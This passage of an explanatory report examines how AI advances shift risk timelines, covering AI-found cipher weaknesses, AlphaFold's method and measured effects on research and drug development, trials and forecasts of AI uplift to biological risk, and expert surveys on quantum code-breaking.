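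Whether such a discovery does more good than harm depends largely on when attackers would have found the flaw themselves. For example, a warning might let defenders replace a weak system by 2028 instead of 2031. If attackers would have found the flaw in 2029, the warning prevents two years of attacks on live systems. If they would have found it only in 2035, defenders would have been safe either way, and the early discovery only adds the risk of a leak. In both cases, attackers who eventually learn of the flaw can still read messages they recorded before the replacement.

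The evidence suggests that attackers would not need very long. Two companies found weaknesses independently within a few months, although they have not said whether these were the same ones. The HAWK attack used known mathematics and cost about $100,000, which many governments and some criminal groups could afford. The main obstacle is access to a sufficiently capable model. Anthropic writes that a year earlier, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers. In their joint statement, the two companies pointed out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research.

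Rapid rediscovery would also limit what a pause could achieve. If the NSA did ask the two companies to stop, it may have wanted to avoid creating new secrets that could leak before the migration is complete. A pause would reduce the danger of theft, but other laboratories could continue, and defenders would learn less about which systems to replace first. Announcing that weaknesses exist while keeping the methods secret would encourage people to act without giving attackers instructions, but rival researchers would also learn that there is something to find.

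The announcement has already changed some plans. Anthropic and OpenAI intend to complete their migrations in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later, and Cloudflare has moved its target from 2029 to 2027. Large technology companies can do this because they control much of their own software. Chris Hickman of the security company Keyfactor warned that operators of critical infrastructure and organisations with few resources may struggle to move fast enough. Some of their equipment cannot run the new algorithms, so they would have to buy new hardware before they could migrate.

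## Protein structure prediction and the studies of what followed

The encryption results of 2026 are too recent for anyone to have measured their consequences. AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind system that largely solved the famous problem of predicting protein structures, became public in July 2021, and economists have since studied what followed.

### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 gets much of its information from evolution. If two amino acids touch in a folded protein, a mutation in one can weaken the contact unless the other changes to match. Positions that tend to change together across related proteins are therefore probably close together in the folded shape, even when they are far apart along the chain. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe a method with roughly five steps:

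1. Search programs look through more than two billion sequences for relatives of the protein. They line these up in a table with one row per sequence and one column per position.
2. A second table holds what the neural network has inferred about each pair of positions. The network refines both tables through 48 blocks of calculation. The distances between any three amino acids must form a possible triangle, so it uses two sides of each triangle to correct the third.
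3. The network turns the tables into a three-dimensional structure. It moves and rotates each amino acid as a separate piece, temporarily ignoring the links in the chain, so that it can adjust all parts at once.
4. It feeds the result back in and repeats the process, making four passes in all.
5. It gives each position a confidence score from 0 to 100.

The network reaches its final structure for some proteins within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a small coronavirus protein, it rearranged the structure several times and needed almost all of its blocks to find the right one.

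The confidence scores help biologists judge which parts of a prediction to trust. They match the real accuracy fairly well, with a correlation of 0.76 across 10,795 protein chains. But Terwilliger and colleagues found that about 10% of the amino acids placed with very high confidence were in meaningfully wrong positions.

### The CASP blind test

Since 1994, a competition called CASP has tested prediction methods every two years. The organisers hand out the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have worked out but not yet published. Teams submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental results.

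The main score is the global distance test. After laying the predicted structure over the real one, assessors calculate

$$\text{GDT} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

where $P_d$ is the percentage of amino acids within $d$ ångströms of their true position. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.) If 60% of the amino acids are within one ångström, 80% within two, 96% within four and all of them within eight, the score is 84. According to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, a score of around 20 means a largely random model. CASP's assessors had long treated 90 as equivalent to experimental accuracy.

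Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, report that through 2016 the winning team's average score rarely exceeded 40. The first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached nearly 90 in 2020. The figures of 40 and 60 probably apply only to the hardest proteins, those with no known relatives, because predictions for easier ones were already much better. On the 2020 targets, AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 0.96 ångströms along the protein's backbone, compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

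Scores for single proteins have hardly risen since. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (2025), Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues explain that most predictions now agree with experiments about as closely as experimental error allows. Most of the remaining poor predictions are for large proteins. Of the 21 targets whose best score was under 90, only three came from proteins shorter than 500 amino acids.

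### What remains unsolved

Complexes of several proteins are harder to predict. In the 2024 round of CASP, the best predictions typically scored about 0.8 out of 1 for finding the contacts between the proteins, even though the organisers had told the teams how many copies of each protein the complex contained. Antibodies attached to their targets are especially difficult, because the two molecules haven't evolved together and so share no pattern of mutations. The best group at this task did poorly on three of eight cases.

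Proteins can change shape, but AlphaFold usually predicts one default shape. A biologist may need to know the shape a protein takes when a drug or another protein binds to it, or when its surroundings become more acidic. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that predictions of alternative shapes were generally poor unless a similar structure was already known, although their test included few examples.

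A structure also doesn't show what a protein does. The biochemist Andrea Pauli spent years trying to find out how Bouncer, a protein on zebrafish eggs, recognises sperm. AlphaFold's predictions led her team to suspect that three sperm proteins, including one that nobody had linked to reproduction, join together to make this recognition possible. The team still had to test this hypothesis in the laboratory.

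### Data, computing power or algorithm

AlphaFold 2 depended on decades of laboratory work. By 2021, experimenters had determined the structures of around 100,000 different proteins. Hill and Stein cite a typical cost of about $100,000 per structure, so repeating that work would cost about $10 billion. AlphaFold 2 also relied on databases of related protein sequences. Its average CASP score fell by 6.1 points when Jumper and colleagues removed two large sequence databases, and its accuracy drops sharply for proteins with fewer than about 30 known related sequences.

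RNA, a close chemical relative of DNA, folds into complicated shapes as proteins do, but far fewer of its structures are known. In 2024, neural networks still predicted RNA structures no better than older methods did. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the shortage of training data is the most likely reason, though RNA may also be inherently harder to predict.

More experimental data cannot explain the jump in accuracy between 2018 and 2020. The experimental structures used to train AlphaFold 2 had all been released by the end of April 2018, so the following two years of experiments added nothing to its training. Competing teams could use the same public structures, but their median errors were almost three times as large as AlphaFold 2's. AlphaFold 2 did better partly because its new design learned more from limited data. Its developers used an early version to predict about 350,000 further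 structures, then trained the final version on the most confident predictions as well as the experimental structures.

Computing power was necessary but not especially scarce. The main training run took about eleven days on 128 cores of Google's AI chips, though the experiments that led to the final design may have used much more computing. The best explanation is that data had accumulated until a better algorithm could use it, as in a hardware overhang but with data in place of machines.

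Once the algorithm existed, its results spread quickly. DeepMind released 365,000 predicted structures in July 2021. A year later, it had released more than 200 million. Predicting the structure of a protein of 384 amino acids takes about a minute on one graphics processor.

### Effects on structural biology

Hill and Stein examined 61,638 experimental structures that researchers deposited in the public Protein Data Bank between 2017 and early 2024, and found no decline in deposits after AlphaFold's release. Leading journals also continued to publish such structures at about the same rate. Researchers were not just finishing old projects, because by the end of the period more than 60% of deposits used data collected after the release.

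Researchers do use AlphaFold in these experiments. In X-ray crystallography, they grow a crystal of the protein, shine X-rays through it and calculate the structure from the resulting pattern. The calculation is much easier if they can start from a similar structure. Before AlphaFold, researchers working on a protein with no known relative could use this shortcut just under half the time, and afterwards that share rose by 21 percentage points. By early 2024, when researchers solved a protein without a close relative this way, they started from an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time.

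This may explain why the total number of structures did not rise either. AlphaFold speeds up the calculation, but researchers still have to grow the crystal and collect the data.

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found that researchers who built on AlphaFold deposited 45% more structures than other structural biologists did, which seems to contradict this result. Both findings can be true. If AlphaFold's users would otherwise have produced a fifth of all structures, a 45% increase in their output would raise the total by only 9%, which could be hard to distinguish from normal variation. Alternatively, AlphaFold may have appealed to researchers who were about to do more structural work anyway.

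The study followed about 435,000 established researchers and 34,000 laboratories. It used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in researchers' output after they first cited AlphaFold, or work based on it, with the change among similar researchers who had cited neither. It matched researchers by field, location and publication record. It also examined adopters of other leading methods in structural biology, and mostly found no comparable rise in deposits.

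That comparison weakens the objection that successful researchers adopt every new tool. It doesn't rule out more specific selection, because someone starting a project on an unknown structure has a particular reason to use AlphaFold. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge that they cannot claim to have isolated a causal effect. Google DeepMind supported the study, but the Innovation Growth Lab, which carried it out, says it kept full control of the methods and report.

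| What changed | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental structures, whole field | Before and after AlphaFold's release | No clear change |
| Experimental structures per researcher | AlphaFold users and other structural biologists | 45% more |
| Publications per researcher | Same | 2.5% more |
| Citations per researcher | Same | 8.1% more |
| Patents citing a researcher's work | Same | 22.6% more |
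| Clinical articles citing a researcher's work | Same | No significant difference |
| Basic research papers per protein | Proteins without and with an earlier experimental structure | 16–25% more |
| Early drug tests per protein | Same | No detectable difference |

The first row and the last two come from Hill and Stein, and the others from Ampudia Vicente and Richardson. The result for publications is the least reliable because users' output was already on a somewhat different trend before they adopted AlphaFold.

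For patents, users of AlphaFold did about as well as users of other leading prediction methods, so the increase may come from working at the frontier of the field rather than from AI specifically. Google DeepMind (2025) highlights that research linked to AlphaFold is twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles. This is true of individual papers, but the researchers and laboratories that adopted AlphaFold saw no significant increase in clinical citations.

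### Research on newly predicted proteins

Hill and Stein's study is a better test of cause because its comparison does not depend on who chose to use AlphaFold. It covers 546,646 proteins, of which only about 8% had an experimental structure before the release. A prediction added little for those proteins but supplied the first structure for the rest. If a lack of structures had been holding back research, papers about the proteins without one should have increased relative to papers about the others.

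Papers about the newly predicted proteins increased relative to the comparison group by 16 to 25% over the period after the release, and by 35 to 40% in 2024 alone. The count excludes papers that report the structures. Before 2021, research on the two groups had been growing at similar rates, which makes it more likely that AlphaFold caused the change. Papers about the newly predicted proteins were about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold, although only about 2% of all the papers did so by 2024.

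Proteins with known structures started with 9 to 18 times as many papers each as those without, because researchers had long concentrated on the most important proteins. Hill and Stein therefore compare growth rates instead of absolute numbers, but something else could still have drawn attention to neglected proteins around 2021.

The result is also relative, so it doesn't show how much additional research took place. Suppose each group accounts for 100 papers a year, and researchers then move ten papers' worth of work from the known proteins to the newly predicted ones. The second group would then have 110 papers to the first group's 90, a relative gain of 22%, but the total would still be 200. AlphaFold may therefore have redirected research more than it accelerated it. That could still be valuable if the previously neglected proteins turn out to be important.

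A second comparison avoids some of these problems but is much less precise. DeepMind did not publish predictions for chains shorter than 15 amino acids, so Hill and Stein compared very short proteins on either side of that limit. Research grew far more on the proteins with predictions, but the plausible relative increase for 2024 ranges from twofold to two-hundredfold. This supports the direction of the main result but gives little information about its size.

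### Predicted materials and a discredited study

In November 2023 DeepMind announced that GNoME, an AI system for materials, had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 380,000 of them stable enough to be promising. As with proteins, AI had predicted far more structures in a short time than laboratories had found in decades.

GNoME's predictions were harder to turn into useful knowledge than AlphaFold's. The proteins that AlphaFold models already exist in nature, but someone has to find a way to make a predicted crystal and a use for it. In 2024 the materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample of GNoME's predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many of the predicted compounds contained scarce radioactive elements. Researchers at a robotic laboratory in Berkeley had reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days,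 but other chemists argued that none of them was new, partly because the automated analysis had mistaken known compounds for new ones. The difficulty of making and identifying materials limited progress at least as much as a shortage of candidates did.

For a few months, there seemed to be strong evidence that AI could speed up the whole path from idea to product. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, released a paper about more than a thousand scientists at a large American company's research laboratory. He reported that the company had given an AI tool to randomly chosen teams at different times, and that the tool led to 44% more new materials, 39% more patent applications and 17% more product prototypes. The leading MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor praised the work.

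In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Acemoglu and Autor also withdrew their support. The figures should therefore not be used as evidence for or against an effect of AI.

The case is a warning to judge studies of this kind by whether outsiders can check their data, as well as by their design. Random assignment would have solved the selection problem that limits the study of AlphaFold's users, so the design was stronger in principle, but the data came from an unnamed company and outsiders could not check them. Hill and Stein mainly use public databases, and Ampudia Vicente and Richardson have published their code, so other researchers can test their more cautious conclusions about cause.

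### From structures to drugs

Drug development has four broad stages. Researchers first establish that a protein plays a part in a disease, then look for molecules that bind to it, test the best candidates in animals and finally run trials in people. The process typically takes 10 to 15 years. Knowing the protein's structure helps most in the second stage, because chemists can see where a molecule might fit.

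Hill and Stein used ChEMBL, a public database of tests that measure how molecules interact with proteins, to look for an effect at that stage. They found no sign that researchers aimed more of these tests at the newly predicted proteins. The estimate is imprecise and could have missed a moderate effect, because only about 1% of the proteins in their sample had any such tests and companies keep much of this work private.

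Hill and Stein suggest explaining this result by how little researchers know about what the newly predicted proteins do. They doubt that scientists had already determined the structures of all the proteins worth targeting. They cite an estimate that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins, while approved drugs target only about 15% of those. If their explanation is right, AlphaFold removed one bottleneck and exposed another, and the extra basic research may lead to drug projects later.

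Even a complete solution to protein structure prediction would shorten drug development only modestly. If determining the structure took one year of a twelve-year project, doing it instantly would still leave eleven years. The saving would be smaller if the structural work had run alongside other research. The remaining stages can take years even when regulators speed up their reviews, as they did during the AIDS epidemic. The HIV drug saquinavir won approval in 1995, six years after scientists published the structure of its target.

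AI can also help to choose targets and design molecules, which saves more time than predicting structures alone. Insilico Medicine used AI for both tasks in developing rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. It reported going from the search for a target to a candidate drug in about 18 months, by early 2021. The results of a mid-stage trial appeared in June 2025, more than four years later. If the AI had finished its part in a day, those results would have come only about a year and a half sooner. In the trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. The results are encouraging, but the trial was too small to settle whether the drug works, and larger trials would take more years.

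Better predictions might also make trials more likely to succeed, which would save more time than a faster search because fewer projects would have to start again. Trials are hard to shorten because researchers have to recruit patients and wait to see whether they improve or suffer side effects. Hill and Stein call clinical trials "a formidable bottleneck" that could remain even if AI greatly improved all the earlier stages.

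AlphaFold cut the time needed for one research step, finding a protein's structure, from months to about a minute. In the basic research that uses structures, the measured gain was around a fifth, and in early drug testing it was too small to detect. It is less clear how far this pattern applies to harmful uses, because someone trying to make a toxin would not need to run clinical trials.

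## Trials and assessments of AI's effect on biological risk

Someone who wanted to cause harm with biology would not need clinical trials, but would still need to know what to do, choose or create a design, make it, and test whether it works. AlphaFold and similar tools mainly help with design. Copying a known weapon takes no new design, so better structure prediction alone would hardly bring that danger closer. Language models could matter more because they can answer questions about every step.

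### Knowledge

By early 2025, language models were beating specialists on written tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether language models help novices with biology tasks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, sometimes with language models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47 people, with scientific backgrounds and programming experience, typically did one longer computer task each, either with models or with only the internet. Participants with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that experts had also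 taken, participants with models beat experts who had the internet but no AI.

The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On one virology test, experts averaged 22% and novices with models 28%, while the latest models alone scored 55 to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Novices may ask the wrong question or fail to recognise the right answer. The study is good evidence that AI makes the first step, acquiring knowledge, easier, but all its tasks took place on a computer.

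### Work in a physical laboratory

The largest public trial of the practical steps found a much smaller effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without guidance on five tasks that imitate the work of producing a virus, in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The assessors did not know who had used AI. The language models were the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off.

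Four people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference is not statistically significant (P = 0.759). The language-model group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with either a large reduction in success or a doubling.

The trial was too small for tasks this hard. Its planners had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language account by the non-profit that ran the trial, points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. Given the trial's results, it is very unlikely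 that mid-2025 models let 40% of novices succeed, but a modest benefit is still possible.

Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model to look for an effect of AI. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. This estimate deserves less weight than the main result because they added the analysis after the trial. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps they tracked, but this is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who gets past one step is more likely to reach the next.

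Most participants, 55% of the internet group and 69% of the AI group, completed a core task that Hong and colleagues had expected to be especially hard because it depends on practical skill that people usually learn from a mentor. Another core task required choosing the right materials, and the models often gave wrong answers on it. People with AI asked for materials sooner, but they were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

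*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later study by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the think-tank RAND, analysed the participants' conversations with the models. It also found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of practical skill was not the only barrier. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, which is a reason to expect a larger effect today, but the study measured only the quality of the advice, not what novices could do with it.

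### Design

*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, assessed the design step before these studies appeared. It concluded that AI tools could design relatively simple biological molecules but not a new virus from scratch, and that they were poor at predicting how a pathogen would cause disease. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on the report, explains that good biological data are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. No dataset comparable to the one used to train AlphaFold links whole viral genomes to their effects on people.

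The National Academies therefore treated new datasets as an early sign of new capabilities. According to *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), they preferred to reassess the risk when specific developments occurred rather than restrict research because of hypothetical dangers.

In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) used AI models to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. The models learn patterns in DNA much as chatbots learn patterns in text. A genome is harder to design than a single protein because its genes have to work together. The team based its designs on a phage that biologists have studied for decades and filtered the results by computer before testing them in the laboratory.

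Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* reports that 16 of roughly 300 designs produced working viruses. These viruses differed from the original, and one used a packaging protein from a distant relative.

If the National Academies meant that AI could not write a working genome for any virus, this result makes their judgement out of date. It does not affect most of the concern about human disease, because the designs followed a known template and testing whether a phage kills bacteria is much easier than testing how a virus would affect a person. The team also deliberately kept viruses that could harm people out of the training data, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about whether the models could design such a virus. This precaution is part of the reason there has been no demonstration.

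The team still had to make and test the designs to find out which ones worked, and about 95% did not. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that AI-generated biological designs in general also need laboratory testing. Faster design therefore gives laboratories more candidates to test, as it did with predicted materials.

### What developers report about their own models

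Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, defines two thresholds for assessing models, one for known weapons and one for novel ones. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the rare experts whom even a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel one.

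Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities, but calls this a conservative choice because it is hard to be sure. It concluded that the model falls short of CB-2 because it lacks original ideas, has poor strategic judgement, is poorly calibrated about technical matters, and makes mistakes that only someone with considerable expertise would catch. Biology experts gave the model a median score of 2 out of 4 for how much it helped them, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third scored it 0. No expert has yet rated any of Anthropic's models as comparable to a world-leading specialist.

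These judgements have become less reassuring over 2026. In April, according to the summary in *CB Threat Models*, Anthropic described the remaining catastrophic risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible". In June, it said that its finding on CB-2 was "a much less clear judgment" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. By September, it called the remaining catastrophic risk from known weapons low.

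The definition of CB-2 also changed during the year. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the older wording was about helping moderately resourced teams with expert support, while the newer wording requires a model to replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic describes the change as a clarification, but the new wording sounds more demanding, so "not crossed" may mean something slightly different after the change.

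Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training to develop biological weapons. Failing to rule this out does not show that the models would provide such help. Anthropic also wrote the thresholds, ran most of the tests and sells the model. Its findings are useful because outsiders rarely see models without safeguards, but the findings are self-reported and the expert ratings come from a small panel.

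### Is practical skill still the limit?

Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI points out in *Tacit Knowledge* that published instructions for most of the relevant techniques have existed for decades. Carrying them out takes tacit knowledge, the unwritten skill that people acquire by failing repeatedly beside someone more experienced. If she is right, AI mainly speeds up getting instructions, which was already fairly easy.

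In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera describes a hypothetical project with seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success. The chance that all seven succeed is under 1%. She concludes that help with some of the steps would leave the odds extremely low, but this depends on how many steps AI improves.

| What AI improves | Chance that all seven steps succeed |
|---|---|
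| Nothing | 0.8% |
| One step, from 50% to certainty | 1.6% |
| Three steps, from 50% to certainty | 6.3% |
| Every step, from 50% to 70% | 8.2% |

Perfecting one step only doubles the chance of success, while a modest improvement in every step raises it about tenfold. The last row uses roughly the 1.4-fold gain that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical task. That gain may not be real, and actual steps are not equally hard or independent. But the table shows why a small average effect across many steps could matter more than a large effect on design.

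Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and their co-authors at SecureBio, who have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, take the opposite view in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026). They argue that the simplest kinds of misuse require only foundational skills, so inexperience offers weak protection. The trial partly supports this, because more than half of the internet group managed the task that was supposed to depend on a mentor. But fewer than 7% of either group completed all three core tasks, even though the organisers provided the laboratory and the materials.

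Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Olvera's side can take this as a sign that people learn laboratory work by watching it. But videos also give anyone guidance without a mentor, and AI systems may become better at showing people what to do.

Automation could reduce the need for skilled laboratory workers. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes a project in which OpenAI's GPT-5 planned more than 36,000 experiments and a robotic laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks carried them out. In six months, the cost of making a harmless test protein fell to $422 per gram, 40% below the previous record. People chose the problem and set the limits of the search, and the largest improvement came when they also supplied better materials. The project shows that software and robots can do a great deal of routine work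 inside a professional facility, but not that a novice could get access to one or direct it.

AI agents are also weak at choosing what to do after an experiment. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked for the next step. The best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments, and a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The score may understate their ability, because the criteria follow what the laboratory decided and another choice might also have worked. The result comes from a company's preprint, but it still suggests that the judgement of 2026 models lags behind their knowledge.

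Even if AI removes these limits, the risk timeline also depends on defences and on how many people want to cause harm. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that people with the motive for a biological attack rarely have the expertise and resources. AI would be most dangerous if it brought motive and means together. The Congressional Research Service describes a US policy of November 2026 that requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, which must check customers and orders.

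A larger trial with current models and harmless tasks could show whether novices are limited mainly by practical skill or by wrong advice. One group of novices would have only the internet, a second would also have the latest models, and a third would get written advice that experts had checked and corrected. The third group would do little better than the first if practical skill is the main limit, but much better if wrong advice is. In the latter case, the second group would catch up with the third as models improved. A fourth group that could hand the physical work to a robotic laboratory would test the effect of automation.

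By a standard calculation, such a trial would need roughly 320 people per group, about four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 6.6% to 13.2%. Governments and AI companies should be able to afford this. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million in public funding and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. It is harder to get results before the tested models are outdated. The first trial ended in August 2025, and by the time its results appeared six months later, developers had already released newer models.

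## Expert forecasts and official deadlines

If better algorithms bring dangerous capabilities closer, experts should have moved their expected dates earlier and cited the algorithms as a reason. Many who forecast when quantum computers will be able to break codes have done so, though they usually cite hardware progress too. Forecasts of AI-enabled biological risk have changed less, and the most recent change was slightly downwards.

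### The yearly survey of quantum experts

Since 2019, Michele Mosca and Marco Piani of the security company evolutionQ have run a survey for the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research organisation. They ask quantum experts how likely someone is to build a machine that can factor a 2048-bit RSA number in under 24 hours, within various periods. The latest edition, the *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, appeared in March 2026 with answers from 26 experts, including Peter Shor. On average, the experts put the chance at 28 to 49% within ten years and 51 to 70% within fifteen.

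Respondents choose from a few broad ranges of probability. Mosca and Piani average the bottoms of the chosen ranges to get 28% and the tops to get 49%, so the gap between the two figures is not a margin of error. The counts in Ivezic's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (2026), a consultant's review of the survey, show that the experts disagree far more than the two averages suggest.

| Chance of the machine within ten years | Number of experts |
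|---|---|
| Under 5% | 7 |
| 5–30% | 6 |
| 30–70% | 7 |
| Over 70% | 6 |

TIME magazine cited a 2025 survey that put the chance within ten years at 39%. The figure probably comes from this survey, because the midpoint between 28% and 49% is 38.5%. It summarizes the average reasonably well, but about half the panel chose ranges entirely above 70% or below 5%.

The higher of the two ten-year averages was 31% in 2023, 34% in 2024 and 49% in 2025. The lower one rose from 19 to 28% between the last two surveys, according to Mosca and Piani (2024), in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*. (Ivezic gives 14% as the starting point, but that was the higher average for five years.)

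Some of this rise would have happened even if nobody had changed their mind, because the ten-year period ends a year later in each survey. In 2024 the higher average was 14% for five years and 34% for ten, a difference of about four points for each extra year. The rise from 31 to 34% is smaller than that, so it does not suggest that the experts expected the machine sooner. The later end date explains about four points of the 15-point rise in 2025, but not the other 11.

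The panel also shrank, from 37 people in 2023 to 32 in 2024 and 26 in 2025. If the only change in the last year had been six of the most sceptical experts leaving, the higher average would have risen from 34% to about 41%. Even this extreme case would leave about four points unexplained after allowing for the extra year. Some experts probably brought their dates forward, unless the panel's membership changed more than its size did.

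The experts gave both algorithms and hardware as reasons. They singled out Gidney's estimate of under a million qubits and the arithmetic by Chevignard and colleagues that made it possible. They also praised Google's Willow chip, and one described progress with neutral atoms as "truly spectacular". Bill Coish of McGill University reviewed the problems of each kind of machine and concluded that they are mainly matters of engineering. He expects someone to break RSA within 15 to 20 years. The survey had no question about how much each advance changed a person's answer, so the 11 points cannot be divided between algorithms and machines.

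Mosca and Piani caution against reading too much into the recent rise. The experts they surveyed from 2019 to 2021 gave higher chances for the mid-2030s than those in the latest survey. Mosca and Piani attribute the dip in 2022 and 2023 to tighter funding and paused research during the pandemic, so part of the rise is a return to earlier opinions.

The survey may also be out of date. The experts answered before the 2026 Pinnacle, Google and Oratomic estimates came out. They were asked only about RSA-2048, although elliptic-curve cryptography will probably be broken first. No respondent was based in China. Of the 22 who commented on secret research, most thought it could shift the date by two years or more.

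### Crowds and models

On the forecasting platform Metaculus, anyone can predict when a quantum computer will first factor one of the RSA numbers, a published list of challenge numbers. This is easier than breaking RSA-2048, because the smallest number on the list has only 100 digits. The median forecast for the question, *When will a quantum computer running Shor's algorithm (or a similar one)*, was April 2039 in January 2025 and January 2040 that July, two months after Gidney's paper. By November 2026, the median was March 2035, and the question page listed Gidney's paper as a key factor.

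If the 2025 paper caused the change in the median, it did so after a delay. Only four more people joined the question between January and July 2025, so most forecasters may not have revisited it. By the time the median moved, the 2026 designs had appeared and hardware had improved, which makes it impossible to isolate the 2025 paper's effect.

Forecasts from small crowds can also shift by years for no obvious reason. Metaculus' *When will it cost less than $1000 to calculate the private key* (2020), a question about breaking RSA-2048, had a median of July 2040 in October 2024 and August 2045 two months later, with about 40 forecasters on both dates. That five-year shift is about as large as the one on the factoring question, which had more forecasters.

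News reports can make the recent change in forecasts look larger than it is. BeInCrypto, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that the factoring forecast had moved from 2052 to 2034. The median was already around 2039 at the start of 2025, so most of that 18-year shift can't be a response to the recent estimates.

*Quantum Horizon*, which uses a model instead of a vote, gives lower probabilities than the expert survey. It puts the chance of a code-breaking machine at about one in six by 2035, 30% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. *Predicting 2030*, a post on the website where Ivezic writes, puts the first practical break of RSA-2048 at around 2030, give or take two years, and lists Gidney's result first among its reasons. Informed people who have read the same papers can disagree by decades, mostly because they expect hardware to improve at very different rates.

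### Forecasts of biological risk

Two forecasting studies of how AI might change the risk of a human-caused epidemic can be compared with later events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports the views of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test.

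Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 reached it by April 2025. They had underestimated how fast models would gain knowledge.

The experts also thought defences could remove most of the added risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. This fell to 0.4% in the same scenario if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to check customers and orders.

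A later group of forecasters made the opposite mistake about laboratory work. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result of the trial by Hong and colleagues. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with language models would complete the three core tasks, but 5.2% did. Virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40%, while superforecasters predicted 16%.

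When 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The small change makes sense because the trial was small and tested models that were already ageing. The forecasters expected the success rate with AI to rise to only 11% by 2030. They would have raised their estimate of the outbreak risk to 0.7% if a new trial had found that AI made novices five times as successful.

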